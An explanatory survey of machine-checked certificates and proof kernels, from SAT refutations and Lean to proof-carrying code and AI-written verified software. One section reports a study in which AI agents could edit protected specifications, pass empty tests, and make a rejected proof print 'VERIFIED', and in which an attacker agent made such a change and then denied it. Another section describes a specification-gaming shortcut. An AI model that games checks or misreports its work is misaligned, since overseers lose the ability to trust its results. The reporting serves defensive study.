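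The next record was for Schur numbers, which concern colouring the numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, where a and b may be equal. With two colours, n can be at most 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5. Each colour after the first is forced, so the argument is a refutation by unit propagation.

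*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that the limit for five colours is 160. A solver can find a colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute. Showing that none exists up to 161 took just over 14 CPU years, and the compressed proof took up 0.88 petabytes in DRAT and 2.18 petabytes in LRAT. Producing the LRAT version took almost 20.5 CPU years, and checking it with the verified ACL2 checker took another 15.6.

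In the graph library of the previous section, checking was usually much faster than solving. Here, converting and checking the certificate took about two and a half times as long as solving, but it let readers rely on a small verified program instead of a solver and search procedures that Heule had specially modified. He didn't verify the program that turned the colouring problem into a formula, because it was only a dozen lines of C.

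Solvers can now avoid the conversion and the storage. CaDiCaL, for example, can write LRAT directly. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that every 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of an empty hexagon. It used cake_lpr to check CaDiCaL's output while the solver was still running, which added little to the running time. Szeider has since solved the hexagon problem again and passed 174 terabytes of certificates to Lean, a proof assistant, without storing any of them. His tool produces a Lean theorem that the formula is unsatisfiable, which other Lean proofs can build on. This takes about 15 times as much computing time as the fastest verified checker he considered, and the user has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

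Szeider also recommends writing the translation from problem to formula in Lean and proving it correct there. A mistaken translation then makes the proof fail, whereas an ordinary checker would accept a correct refutation of the wrong formula. Streaming, however, leaves no certificate for others to check, so they must either trust that the check took place or repeat the whole computation.

### The SAT Competition's proof requirement

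Developers compare their solvers each year at the SAT Competition. Its organisers have required certificates in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues date the requirement for the main track to 2016. The 2026 rules (*Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*) require satisfying assignments in every track and proofs of unsatisfiability in the main track. A wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver. Each team chooses the checker for its proofs, and the competition's *Output Format* describes several verified options, including cake_lpr.

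This gives developers a reason to support certificates even if their users haven't asked for them. However, some techniques are still hard to certify efficiently, and certificates keep growing. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte. In the worst case, certificates are exponentially larger than the formula, unless the problem classes NP and coNP turn out to be the same.

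### Theories, rules and preprocessing

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept formulas that also involve numbers, functions and other kinds of data. Verification tools rely heavily on them. Verus, for example, which checks Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into a series of queries and accepts the program if the SMT solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for each.

Inside an SMT solver, a SAT solver treats a condition such as x > 0 as an ordinary true/false variable. A second component supplies clauses that express what the conditions mean, such as "x > 0 and x < 0 are not both true". A certificate has to justify these clauses too. For linear arithmetic, it can use multipliers, as with the linear programs in the previous section. The certificate also has to cover the changes the solver makes to the formula before it starts, such as simplifying terms or introducing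 new symbols, because a mistake there could make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The RAT rule is no longer safe in this setting. Suppose the formula consists only of the condition x > 5. No clause contains the negation of x < 3, so the rule would let a certificate add x < 3. This would be harmless if the two conditions were unrelated true/false variables, but no number satisfies both.

An answer-set program consists of rules such as "a if b", and an answer set is a collection of facts that satisfies the rules and in which no facts depend only on each other. With the two rules "a if b" and "b if a", the collection {a, b} satisfies both rules but isn't an answer set, because a and b support only each other. A claim that no answer set exists may rely on ruling out such circular support, so the certificate has to justify that reasoning too. Solvers can also claim that an answer set is optimal,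 meaning that no other answer set is better.

Certification is less established for SMT solvers. Fazekas and colleagues describe proof production for SMT as highly sought after and still in progress. The 2026 rules of SMT-COMP, the annual competition for these solvers, list five tracks, including one for validating satisfying models, but none for proofs.

### Checkers written by AI agents

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026), Philipp reports using AI agents to fill much of this gap. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every proof and every line of code in what Philipp calls a "verification farm". A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody read the generated code or proofs. Philipp assumed that any agent might make mistakes or cheat to get a passing result, and that any solver might be wrong.

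For each kind of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle, then a checker and a proof that the checker is sound. Isabelle's code generator turned the checker into a slow reference version. Other agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. After review, the farm blocked the implementing agents from changing the specifications. Each component came with a list of everything its users still had to trust, and a separate agent reran all the tests before the component went into use.

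Relying on the fast checkers was circular, because they depended on Verus, which depends on z3. The agents therefore modified z3 to write a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer, and ran the farm's checkers on the certificates from the fast checkers' own verification. The Isabelle reference checker doesn't depend on Verus or z3, so a z3 bug that let a faulty Rust checker through would also have to get past the Isabelle checker. Another program checked the last step of Verus's translation, to ensure that it produced the correct queries.

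All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them. The other 16 involved bit-level operations, for which the farm has only one checker. The certification and translation checks took about as long in total as Verus's own run. The 20 packages were the three fast checkers and 17 small examples written by Philipp or his agents, so the result is little evidence of how much of other people's code the farm could handle.

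For answer-set programming, the agents modified the solver clingo and ran it 16,015 times under 100 combinations of options. In 322 runs it wrote no proof because the format didn't support those options. Of the remaining 15,693 runs, 15,662 produced proofs that both checkers accepted, and 31 produced no valid proof. The fast LRAT checker for ordinary SAT solvers was as fast as the quickest unverified checker on one processor thread, and took 38% of that time on eight.

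A user of the farm still has to trust:

- Isabelle's kernel, its code generator and the compiler for the reference checkers;
- the Rust compiler and the front end of Verus, in which Philipp knows of three soundness bugs;
- the programs that read the input files and print the verdicts;
- the specifications, which come to about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and as many again in the copies for Verus;
- the tools that stop agents from editing the specifications.

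Philipp's tests suggest that the last of these was the weakest. He planted defects to see whether the farm would catch them. The verified checker rejected all five false LRAT certificates, and the translation checks stopped all 39 attacks on them. But 14 of the 17 defects aimed at the farm's working rules got through. For example, an agent could change a protected specification with an ordinary shell command, and tests that checked nothing passed. An AI agent that Philipp had asked to act as an attacker made a change that let an outside setting make the program print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. All 17 attacks failed after he fixed the tools, but he had designed the fixes for those attacks.

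Philipp also had agents independently review the specification behind the translation checks six times. The specification failed four of those reviews, even though the farm's own program had reported complete success every time. In one case, the farm certified a false claim because two programs split the same text into symbols differently. Philipp acknowledges that the agents all came from one family of models and might share blind spots.

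### Defects in existing checkers and solvers

Comparing the new checkers with existing tools exposed soundness defects in three proof checkers. One of them, lrat-check, which comes with DRAT-trim, accepted a step that adds the empty clause even if the hints led to no conflict or there were no hints. For example, it accepted a one-line certificate that adds the empty clause for the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), which is true whenever x₂ is. Another LRAT checker, lrat-trim, also accepted an invalid proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

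The defect in DRAT-trim itself was that it read numbers with a leading zero as octal, so −010 became −8. The formula "x₈ is true and x₁₀ is false" is satisfiable, but if a file wrote the second literal as −010, DRAT-trim read the formula as "x₈ is true and x₈ is false" and accepted a one-line refutation, which was valid only for the misread formula.

Sundance, a new SMT solver, had a similar fault. It ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it could produce a valid proof about withdrawn conditions. Philipp's LRAT checker accepted such a proof because the formula it received was unsatisfiable. To prevent this, the farm's SMT checkers read the original query themselves and reject assumptions that aren't in force.

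Some solvers gave wrong answers. In its default configuration, z3 declared a problem about finite sets unsatisfiable. The problem was to find a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members, and the full set is a solution. The solver clasp, which is part of clingo, reported that a program with two answer sets had none. When a program also had an objective to optimize, the same defect made clasp report a suboptimal answer as optimal. The defect affects programs written directly in clasp's intermediate format, because clingo's usual first stage avoids the pattern that triggers it.

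None of these solver faults affected the queries the farm had certified. Philipp reported the defects in DRAT-trim, lrat-trim, Sundance, z3 and clasp on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both faults he reported, and z3's maintainers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. He had heard nothing about DRAT-trim by then. Someone else had already reported the defect in lrat-check and proposed a fix.

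## Proof kernels: from LCF to Lean

A SAT solver's certificate settles a question that has been encoded in finitely many true/false variables. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, such as every whole number or every arrangement of balls in space, and need general reasoning. Proof assistants let people write such reasoning in a formal language and check it by machine. Much of their code searches for proofs, reads mathematical notation or displays results, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is free of bugs. Their designers therefore let only one small part, the kernel, accept proofs.

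### Theorems as a protected type

Robin Milner built the first LCF system (Logic for Computable Functions) at Stanford in 1972. Its users stated a goal and split it into smaller goals with a fixed set of commands, while the program stored the whole formal proof in memory. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, memory limited the size of proofs, and users could not easily add commands. Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) reports that dozens of researchers shared the computer, which could address little more than a megabyte.

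Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and started work on a successor, Edinburgh LCF, that solved both problems. It performs each step of a proof but keeps only the resulting theorem, much as a lecturer erases earlier steps from a small blackboard to make room for later ones. Because the system doesn't store proofs, it needs another way to ensure that every theorem has been proved.

Milner's solution was a new programming language, ML, which gives every value a type, such as number or formula, and rejects programs that confuse the types. Theorems have their own type, thm. A program can get a thm only by taking one of the logic's axioms or by calling one of a few functions, each of which applies one inference rule. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*, quotes the preface to the 1979 book on the system: "only inferences can compute such values".

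### A derivation as function calls

Suppose we want to prove that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. The notation A ⊢ b means that b follows from the assumptions A. Three rules are enough:

- `assume(a)` returns the theorem a ⊢ a.
- `mp(s, t)` needs a theorem s that concludes a ⇒ b and a theorem t that concludes exactly a. It returns a theorem that concludes b and keeps the assumptions of both. Given anything else, it stops with an error.
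- `disch(a, t)` takes a theorem t that concludes b, removes a from its assumptions, and returns a theorem that concludes a ⇒ b.

The proof takes eight calls:

```
t1 = assume(p ⇒ q)       p ⇒ q ⊢ p ⇒ q
t2 = assume(q ⇒ r)       q ⇒ r ⊢ q ⇒ r
t3 = assume(p)           p ⊢ p
t4 = mp(t1, t3)          p ⇒ q, p ⊢ q
t5 = mp(t2, t4)          p ⇒ q, q ⇒ r, p ⊢ r
t6 = disch(p, t5)        p ⇒ q, q ⇒ r ⊢ p ⇒ r
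t7 = disch(q ⇒ r, t6)    p ⇒ q ⊢ (q ⇒ r) ⇒ (p ⇒ r)
t8 = disch(p ⇒ q, t7)    ⊢ (p ⇒ q) ⇒ ((q ⇒ r) ⇒ (p ⇒ r))
```

Writing out every call to the primitive rules by hand is tedious, so users rely on programs called tactics, which work backwards from a goal to find the calls that prove it. *Extensibility and LCF* explains that a tactic can search in any way its programmer likes, because only the primitive rules can create theorems.

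Suppose a buggy tactic tries to deduce p from p ⇒ q and q by calling `mp(t1, assume(q))`. The call fails because the second theorem concludes q, not p. If a hostile programmer tries to bypass the rules by writing ⊢ p directly as a value of type thm, ML rejects the program. A bad tactic can still run forever, fail, or prove something other than the goal. For example, it could call `assume(p)` and return p ⊢ p, which has the right conclusion but assumes what the user wanted to prove. The final theorem therefore has to match the goal in its assumptions as well as its conclusion.

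The tactic runs inside the same program as the kernel, so the guarantee also depends on ML protecting the theorem type. Hales, Adams and colleagues report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) that experts consider a false theorem extremely unlikely in HOL Light, a modern LCF-style proof assistant, unless a user deliberately hacks the system.

In this design, the sequence of calls serves as the certificate. The kernel checks it as the tactic produces it, and, as with the streamed SAT refutations in the previous section, no record of it is kept, so anyone who doubts the theorem has to run the proof again.

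### Proof objects and the de Bruijn criterion

The alternative is to store the proof. Paulson distinguishes the proof document, which is the script a user writes, from the proof object, which records each step as an application of the logic's rules. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, if a small independent program can check its proofs. A sceptic can write that program herself and then needs to trust only it and the logic. The proof object is a certificate in the sense of the first section, and her program is the checker.

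The drawback is the size of the proof objects. Paulson, who works on Isabelle, an assistant in the LCF tradition, writes that it is still not difficult to run out of memory. But stored proofs have other uses. Peano Lab's teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* notes that developers can test the checker by altering stored proofs, since it ought to reject the damaged ones.

Neither design requires anyone to read the proof script. Paulson still wants scripts to be legible, because a reader may notice that a definition is wrong when the steps don't follow the expected reasoning.

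### From source text to a checked term in Lean

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, follows the proof-object design. It treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) illustrates this with a real number ρ, which has the type ℝ, and a proof h that ρ is less than 1, which has the type ρ < 1. Checking a proof then means checking that a value has the claimed type. A proof of p → q (Lean's notation for p ⇒ q) is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.

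The theorem from the LCF example looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (hpq : p → q) (hqr : q → r) :
    p → r := by
  intro hp
  exact hqr (hpq hp)
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, and `hpq` and `hqr` name proofs of the two assumptions. The claim p → r comes after the colon, and `by` introduces tactics. The first tactic, `intro hp`, assumes p, names its proof `hp`, and leaves r as the goal. The second supplies a proof of r.

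A component called the elaborator translates this text into a fully explicit expression, or term. Users leave a lot out when they write mathematics. For example, x + 1 doesn't show what kind of number x is or which addition applies, so the elaborator has to work this out. It also runs the tactics, which here build the term

`fun p q r hpq hqr hp => hqr (hpq hp)`

where `fun` introduces a function and the names before the arrow are its inputs.

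The kernel receives the statement and the term and works out the term's type. Since `hpq` turns proofs of p into proofs of q and `hp` is a proof of p, `hpq hp` is a proof of q. Applying `hqr` to that proof gives a proof of r, so the type of the whole function matches the statement. If a faulty tactic had produced `hqr hp`, the kernel would have rejected it, because `hqr` takes a proof of q and `hp` is a proof of p.

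A failed proof usually never reaches the kernel. In his 2026 slides, de Moura, Lean's chief architect, tries to prove that reversing the list 1, 2, 3 leaves it unchanged. A tactic reduces the goal to `False`, and Lean reports that the goal is unsolved. The elaborator also has its own type checker. Carneiro (2024) describes the kernel as a backup against bugs in the much larger elaborator. But users still depend on the elaborator to translate the statement as they meant it.

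Lean's kernel can also calculate. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can be just `rfl`, the principle that everything equals itself. The kernel must evaluate 2 + 2 to check that the two sides agree. This keeps proofs short but makes the kernel more complicated. The kernel must also check definitions of new types, such as lists or trees, because a badly formed definition could make the logic contradictory.

Kernels therefore differ greatly in size. HOL Light's has ten inference rules, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code. Van Doorn (2025) tentatively put Lean's own kernel at about 20,000 lines, though he didn't think its developers had tried to make it as small as possible. A Lean checker written in Rust has a core of over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports, according to MadMode's blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Even 20,000 lines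 is little next to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which de Moura puts at more than 2.2 million lines. But it is far more than a sceptical user could check in an afternoon, and Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reports that developers introduced soundness bugs when they extended the kernel for speed.

### Axioms and "sorry"

A proof has to start somewhere, and most Lean proofs rely on some or all of three standard axioms:

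- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation sorts objects into groups, related objects belong to the same group. For example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, Lean may pick one, even if nobody can say which.

Carneiro earlier showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory plus some axioms about very large sets is consistent. He now writes that this proof doesn't directly cover some features added in Lean 4. He also found an error in a related argument that each term has essentially one type, but the consistency proof can avoid that argument.

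Users can declare further axioms, and the kernel will accept proofs that use them. A mathematician might legitimately assume a published theorem that nobody has formalised yet, and everything she derives then depends on that theorem. But someone could also declare the axiom 0 = 1 and prove any statement from it.

The word `sorry` lets a user leave a gap in a proof and carry on with the rest. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of any statement. Lean's editor shows a blue double tick next to a proved theorem, and according to the Lean reference manual, the tick appears even if the theorem relies on an earlier one whose proof has a gap. The command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and for `chain` it reports none. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the argument has a gap somewhere.

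The list also shows whether a proof relies on compiled code. Lean can run a long calculation as an ordinary program and accept the result without having the kernel repeat it. Up to version 4.28, the list showed the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` for such proofs. Since version 4.29, the tactics that do this add a separate axiom for each calculation. According to the manual, external checkers can't check these proofs because they don't have access to Lean's compiler.

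### Export and independent kernels

Lean tactics are programs that can do anything on the user's computer while Lean builds a proof. A hostile file could use Lean's low-level functions to add a theorem that the kernel never checked, or change how Lean interprets a theorem's statement. The manual therefore recommends stronger checks for files that may be deliberately misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

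Checking the proof outside Lean avoids this problem. A program called lean4export writes definitions, theorems and proof terms to a text file in the kernel's language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes how another program then checks the file. For each entry, it confirms that the name is new and that the stated type really is a type. For each theorem, it also works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. Finally, it prints the theorems the user asked about.

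The user doesn't have to trust the exporter. If it damages a proof, the check should fail, and if it changes the statement, the printed version will show the change, though the reader may miss it. The guide warns that an adversary could alter a definition several layers down or use characters that look identical to the usual ones.

A tool called comparator reduces this risk. The user writes the statement in her own file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox meant to isolate the proof's code from the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof, checks it outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel and optionally another kernel, and confirms that the proved statement matches the user's. She still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox and her own statement, and assume that no single bug affects every kernel she used.

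Developers have now written many kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests them, had five checkers in February 2026, according to Bailey and Breitner (2026). By November it also listed kernels written in Haskell, C#, Solidity (a language for blockchain programs) and TeX (a typesetting system). In the arena's Mathlib test, at least ten kernels besides the official one accepted the whole library. The official kernel took 33.7 minutes and nanoda, which is written in Rust, took 16. Bailey, who wrote nanoda, explained that it can use simpler data structures because it only does checking.

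Like other programs, two kernels can make the same mistake if their programmers learned from the same source (see the first section). Carneiro derived his kernel, lean4lean, directly from the official C++ code, so the Lean Kernel Arena describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda's developer worked independently and in another language, so agreement between nanoda and the official kernel is stronger evidence than agreement between lean4lean and the official kernel. But lean4lean has the advantage of being written in Lean, which lets Carneiro prove theorems about it, and he has already proved parts of it correct.

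### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the face-centred cubic packing, the usual way of stacking oranges. That packing fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Ferguson and Hales found a proof in 1998, but it combined a long mathematical text with large computer calculations. The referees checked many individual claims and found all of them essentially correct. According to Lagarias, whom Hales and colleagues quote, the referees reached "a strong degree of conviction" about the approach, but the nature of the proof made it hard for people to check every step reliably. The full proof was published in 2006 without their complete certification.

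In January 2003 Hales had announced Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally. The text of the proof shows that any counterexample would have to match one of a finite list of graphs. Three sets of computer calculations support the argument:

- In Isabelle, the researchers proved that their list of 18,762 graphs covers every case.
- In HOL Light, they proved more than 23,000 inequalities about lengths and angles, which took about 5,000 processor-hours.
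- Also in HOL Light, they ruled out the graphs on the list by showing that 43,078 linear programs have no solution.

For the linear programs, they used certificates like the multipliers in the section on graph and optimisation algorithms. An outside program, which nobody had to trust, found the multipliers, and HOL Light used them to derive a contradiction from the constraints.

The 23,000 inequalities about lengths and angles took so long to verify because HOL Light's small kernel has no built-in arithmetic, so it must derive the result of every sum and product as a theorem. The original C++ program was much faster, but anyone relying on it had to trust the C++ code and the processor's rounding.

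The last of these calculations finished in August 2014. In October a second run, on computers at Radboud University, took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. The team also recorded the steps of the main argument, leaving the three sets of calculations as assumptions, and replayed those steps in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant. Replaying the recorded proof takes about forty minutes, compared with about five hours for running the original scripts, because the recording leaves out the search. LCF-style systems can therefore meet the de Bruijn criterion too, if someone modifies them to save their proof steps.

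The referees had checked a selection of claims, but the kernels checked almost all of the formal argument step by step. The main exception was the list of graphs. The researchers proved in Isabelle that a procedure generates every graph that matters, but deriving its output step by step would have taken too much time and memory. Isabelle therefore translated the procedure into an ordinary program, ran it, and accepted its result, which was that every generated graph was on the list.

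During the formalisation, the team corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant error, which was in the hardest part of the original text. They also found a bug in the original program that listed the graphs. The bug had not affected the 1998 proof, but it had left two graphs out of an early draft of the new one. The formal proof follows the new version, so Hales and colleagues don't claim that the original proof is free of errors.

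The formalisation also means an auditor no longer has to follow the geometry, but must still confirm that the scripts run, that nobody has added axioms, and that the definitions mean what they should. Hales and colleagues thought an error was most likely in a single statement about graphs, which they had translated by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light.

### What acceptance proves

If the kernel is sound, its acceptance of a proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't show that the statement means what its name suggests. Flyspeck's final theorem represents a packing by the set V of the balls' centres. Each ball has radius 1, so any two centres must be at least 2 apart. The theorem states that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most

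πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing by r³ gives the density, and the second term, which allows for balls at the edge, becomes negligible as r grows.

Suppose somebody had typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition of a packing. The theorem would then cover only arrangements with wide gaps between the balls. The kernel would still accept it, because the bound also holds for these sparser arrangements, and the theorem would still be called `the_kepler_conjecture`. To guard against such mistakes, Hales and colleagues proved a further theorem that confirms the basic properties of the definitions they used. It checks the definition of π by showing that π/4 differs from the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, up to the term ±1/(2n+1), by at most 1/(2n+3).

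Paulson considers wrong definitions the most important risk after a proof has passed the kernel. The danger is smaller in mathematics, where the definitions usually already exist, than in computer security. There he has often seen researchers formalise a system in a dubious way that favoured the result they wanted.

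## Proof-carrying code and AI-written verified software

Paulson's worry about dubious formalisations applies most when the people who want a proof also write the definitions. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, the person running a program decides what counts as safe, and the supplier has to prove that the program is safe.

George Necula and Peter Lee developed the scheme at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 and 1997 to solve a practical problem. Some programs run much faster if they can install small routines of their own inside the operating system, but a single bad instruction there could overwrite anybody's data. Operating systems usually dealt with this by interpreting the routine and checking each memory access, by inserting checks into its code, or by accepting only routines written in a safe language. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*,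 proposed that the operating system should demand a proof instead. (The "kernel" in their title is the core of an operating system, not of a proof assistant, so the operating system is called the host below.)

### How the host checks a program it doesn't trust

The scheme has four steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It consists of rules for turning machine code into a logical formula, the axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition, which describes what will be true whenever the host calls the code.
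2. The producer writes a routine in machine code, proves the formula for it, and sends the code and the proof together.
3. The host applies its rules to the code it received and computes the formula itself. This formula is the verification condition.
4. The host checks that the proof is a valid proof of exactly this formula. If it is, the host runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

In the terms of the first section, the machine code is the answer, the proof is the certificate, and the policy is the specification.

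Suppose the host keeps two 8-byte words for each process, a tag and a data word. The process may read both, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The host calls the process's routine with the address of the tag in register r0. Here is a simplified version of Necula and Lee's example, which adds 1 to the data:

```
1  load r2 from address r0         (the tag)
2  if r2 = 0, go to line 6
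3  load r1 from address r0 + 8     (the data)
4  r1 = r1 + 1
5  store r1 at address r0 + 8
6  return
```

Let rd(a) mean that the policy allows reading at address a, and wr(a) that it allows writing there. The host works backwards from the last line. A store adds the condition wr(a), a load adds rd(a), and a branch makes the conditions on each side depend on the outcome of the test. Line 4 adds nothing, because no later address depends on r1. The verification condition for the whole routine is

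rd(r0) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ wr(r0 + 8)),

where ∧ means "and". The host's precondition is

rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)).

The proof takes only a few steps, because each part of the first formula follows directly from the second. Necula and Lee's own routine reorders the instructions and finds the tag by adding 8 to an address and then subtracting it again, so its proof also needs a rule of arithmetic. The code and proof together were 340 bytes, and the host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

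To show that the verification condition is strong enough, Necula and Lee describe an imaginary processor that checks every memory access against the policy and gets stuck if one is forbidden. They prove that if the condition has a proof and the precondition holds at the start, the imaginary processor never gets stuck. A real processor makes no such checks, but it behaves the same way because none of them would have failed.

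### Why tampering can't make the code unsafe

An attacker could change the package before it reaches the host. If she deletes line 2, the routine writes to the data word regardless of the tag. The host computes a new condition, which requires wr(r0 + 8) in every case. The enclosed proof doesn't prove this formula, and the attacker can't write one that does, because the precondition allows writing only when the tag isn't zero. If she alters the proof instead, it will contain an invalid step, prove some other formula, or still be a valid proof of the right one. The host rejects the proof in the first two cases, and in the third the code is still safe.

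She could also change line 4 to add 2. This leaves the verification condition unchanged, so the old proof still passes and the host runs the altered routine. The host is in no danger, but the process's owner gets the wrong number. The proof is a partial certificate, meaning it covers one checkable property of the code, here safe use of memory, and not everything the owner wanted.

A digital signature would have caught this change, because it shows who signed the code and that nobody has altered it since. But as Necula and Lee point out, a producer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

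### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, short routines that look at each packet arriving from the network and decide whether a program wants it. The policy let a filter read the packet, use 16 bytes of scratch memory and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it halts. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof | Time to check |
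|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds after they added some facts about arithmetic.

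Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The proved filters were about ten times faster than interpreted ones. They were also about 25% faster than filters with inserted memory checks, even though Necula and Lee had relaxed the rules for the filters with checks. The TCP filter made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with inserted checks. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

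None of the four filters contains a loop. If a program does, the producer must supply an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in the loop. The host doesn't have to trust the invariant, because the verification condition requires a proof that it holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. Necula and Lee certified one routine with a loop, a checksum of 39 instructions. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. They also warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program size, although theirs had not.

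### Foundational proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C, but the host also had to trust the rules that produce the verification condition, and the axioms. For example, a + b − b = a holds for all whole numbers, but a 64-bit register wraps around to zero when a sum gets too large, so on a processor the equation holds only if a fits in a register. An axiom without this restriction would let a producer prove false statements. The theorem about the imaginary processor, which justifies the rules, was proved on paper.

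In 2001 Andrew Appel of Princeton proposed foundational proof-carrying code, which takes these rules and axioms out of the trusted base. The host defines, in a general-purpose logic, what each instruction does to the registers and memory and which states are safe. The producer then has to prove from these definitions that the program never reaches an unsafe state. She can still use rules like Necula and Lee's, but must first prove them as theorems, which the host also checks. The host then has to trust only the logic, its proof checker, the description of the processor and the definition of safety. The drawback is that the extra proofs are much harder than the proof for a single packet filter.

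Some recent tools follow the same approach. Veil, for example, is built on Lean and verifies protocols for networked computers. According to de Moura, its verification-condition generator comes with a proof that it is sound.

### Translation validation and verified compilers

Most programmers write in a higher-level language and want the machine code to behave like their source code, which is a stronger requirement than memory safety. Translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced in 1998, checks this after each run of the compiler. A separate validator compares the source with the output and tries to prove that they behave the same.

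Suppose a compiler replaces x / 2 with a faster instruction that shifts the bits of x one place to the right. The validator can use an SMT solver to search for a value of x where the results differ. If x is signed, the solver finds x = −1, where division in C rounds towards zero and gives 0 but the shift gives −1, so the validator rejects the translation. If x is the length of a list and so can't be negative, no such value exists and the validator accepts the translation.

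A validator may also fail to find a proof for a correct translation and raise a false alarm. A certifying compiler, like the one by Namjoshi and Zuck in the first section, makes this less likely by supplying the proof, so the validator doesn't have to search for one.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. They proved once, in Coq, that any machine code the compiler produces behaves as the source program prescribes. Its users don't need to check individual runs, but its developers have to update the proof whenever they change a verified part. This can be a lot of work if the target machine keeps changing. De Moura describes a verified compiler of this kind for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. It has about 200,000 lines of Lean, and the chip's instruction set changes several times a week. With translation validation, developers can rewrite an optimisation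 freely as long as the validator can still verify the result.

The two approaches can be combined. CompCert assigns variables to registers with an unverified program, then checks the result with a validator that Leroy's group proved correct. When researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated C programs in 2011, they found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

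### How a model writes a program and its proof

For decades, proofs were too expensive to write for most software. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) cites seL4, a verified operating-system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. A language model can attempt a proof far more cheaply.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" for producing a program and its proof from a formal specification, in contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from a description in ordinary language. One of their Lean tasks is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits with the lowest digit first:

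```
def add (v1 v2 : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem add_spec (v1 v2 : List Int)
    (h1 : valid_bitstr v1) (h2 : valid_bitstr v2) :
    valid_bitstr (add v1 v2) ∧
    str2int (add v1 v2) = str2int v1 + str2int v2 := by sorry
```

In the definitions supplied with the task, `valid_bitstr` holds for lists of zeros and ones, and `str2int` turns such a list into a number. The model has to replace the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof. For 3 + 1, `add` could receive [1, 1] and [1] and return [0, 0, 1].

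The obvious program works through both lists and carries a 1 where necessary. The theorem doesn't include carries, so the model first has to prove a more general one, that the digits produced from v1, v2 and a carry c represent the sum of all three. The model could instead write a program that calls `str2int` on both lists, adds the numbers and writes the sum in binary, which would meet the specification by reusing its definitions. Bursuc and colleagues partly block such shortcuts in the other two languages.

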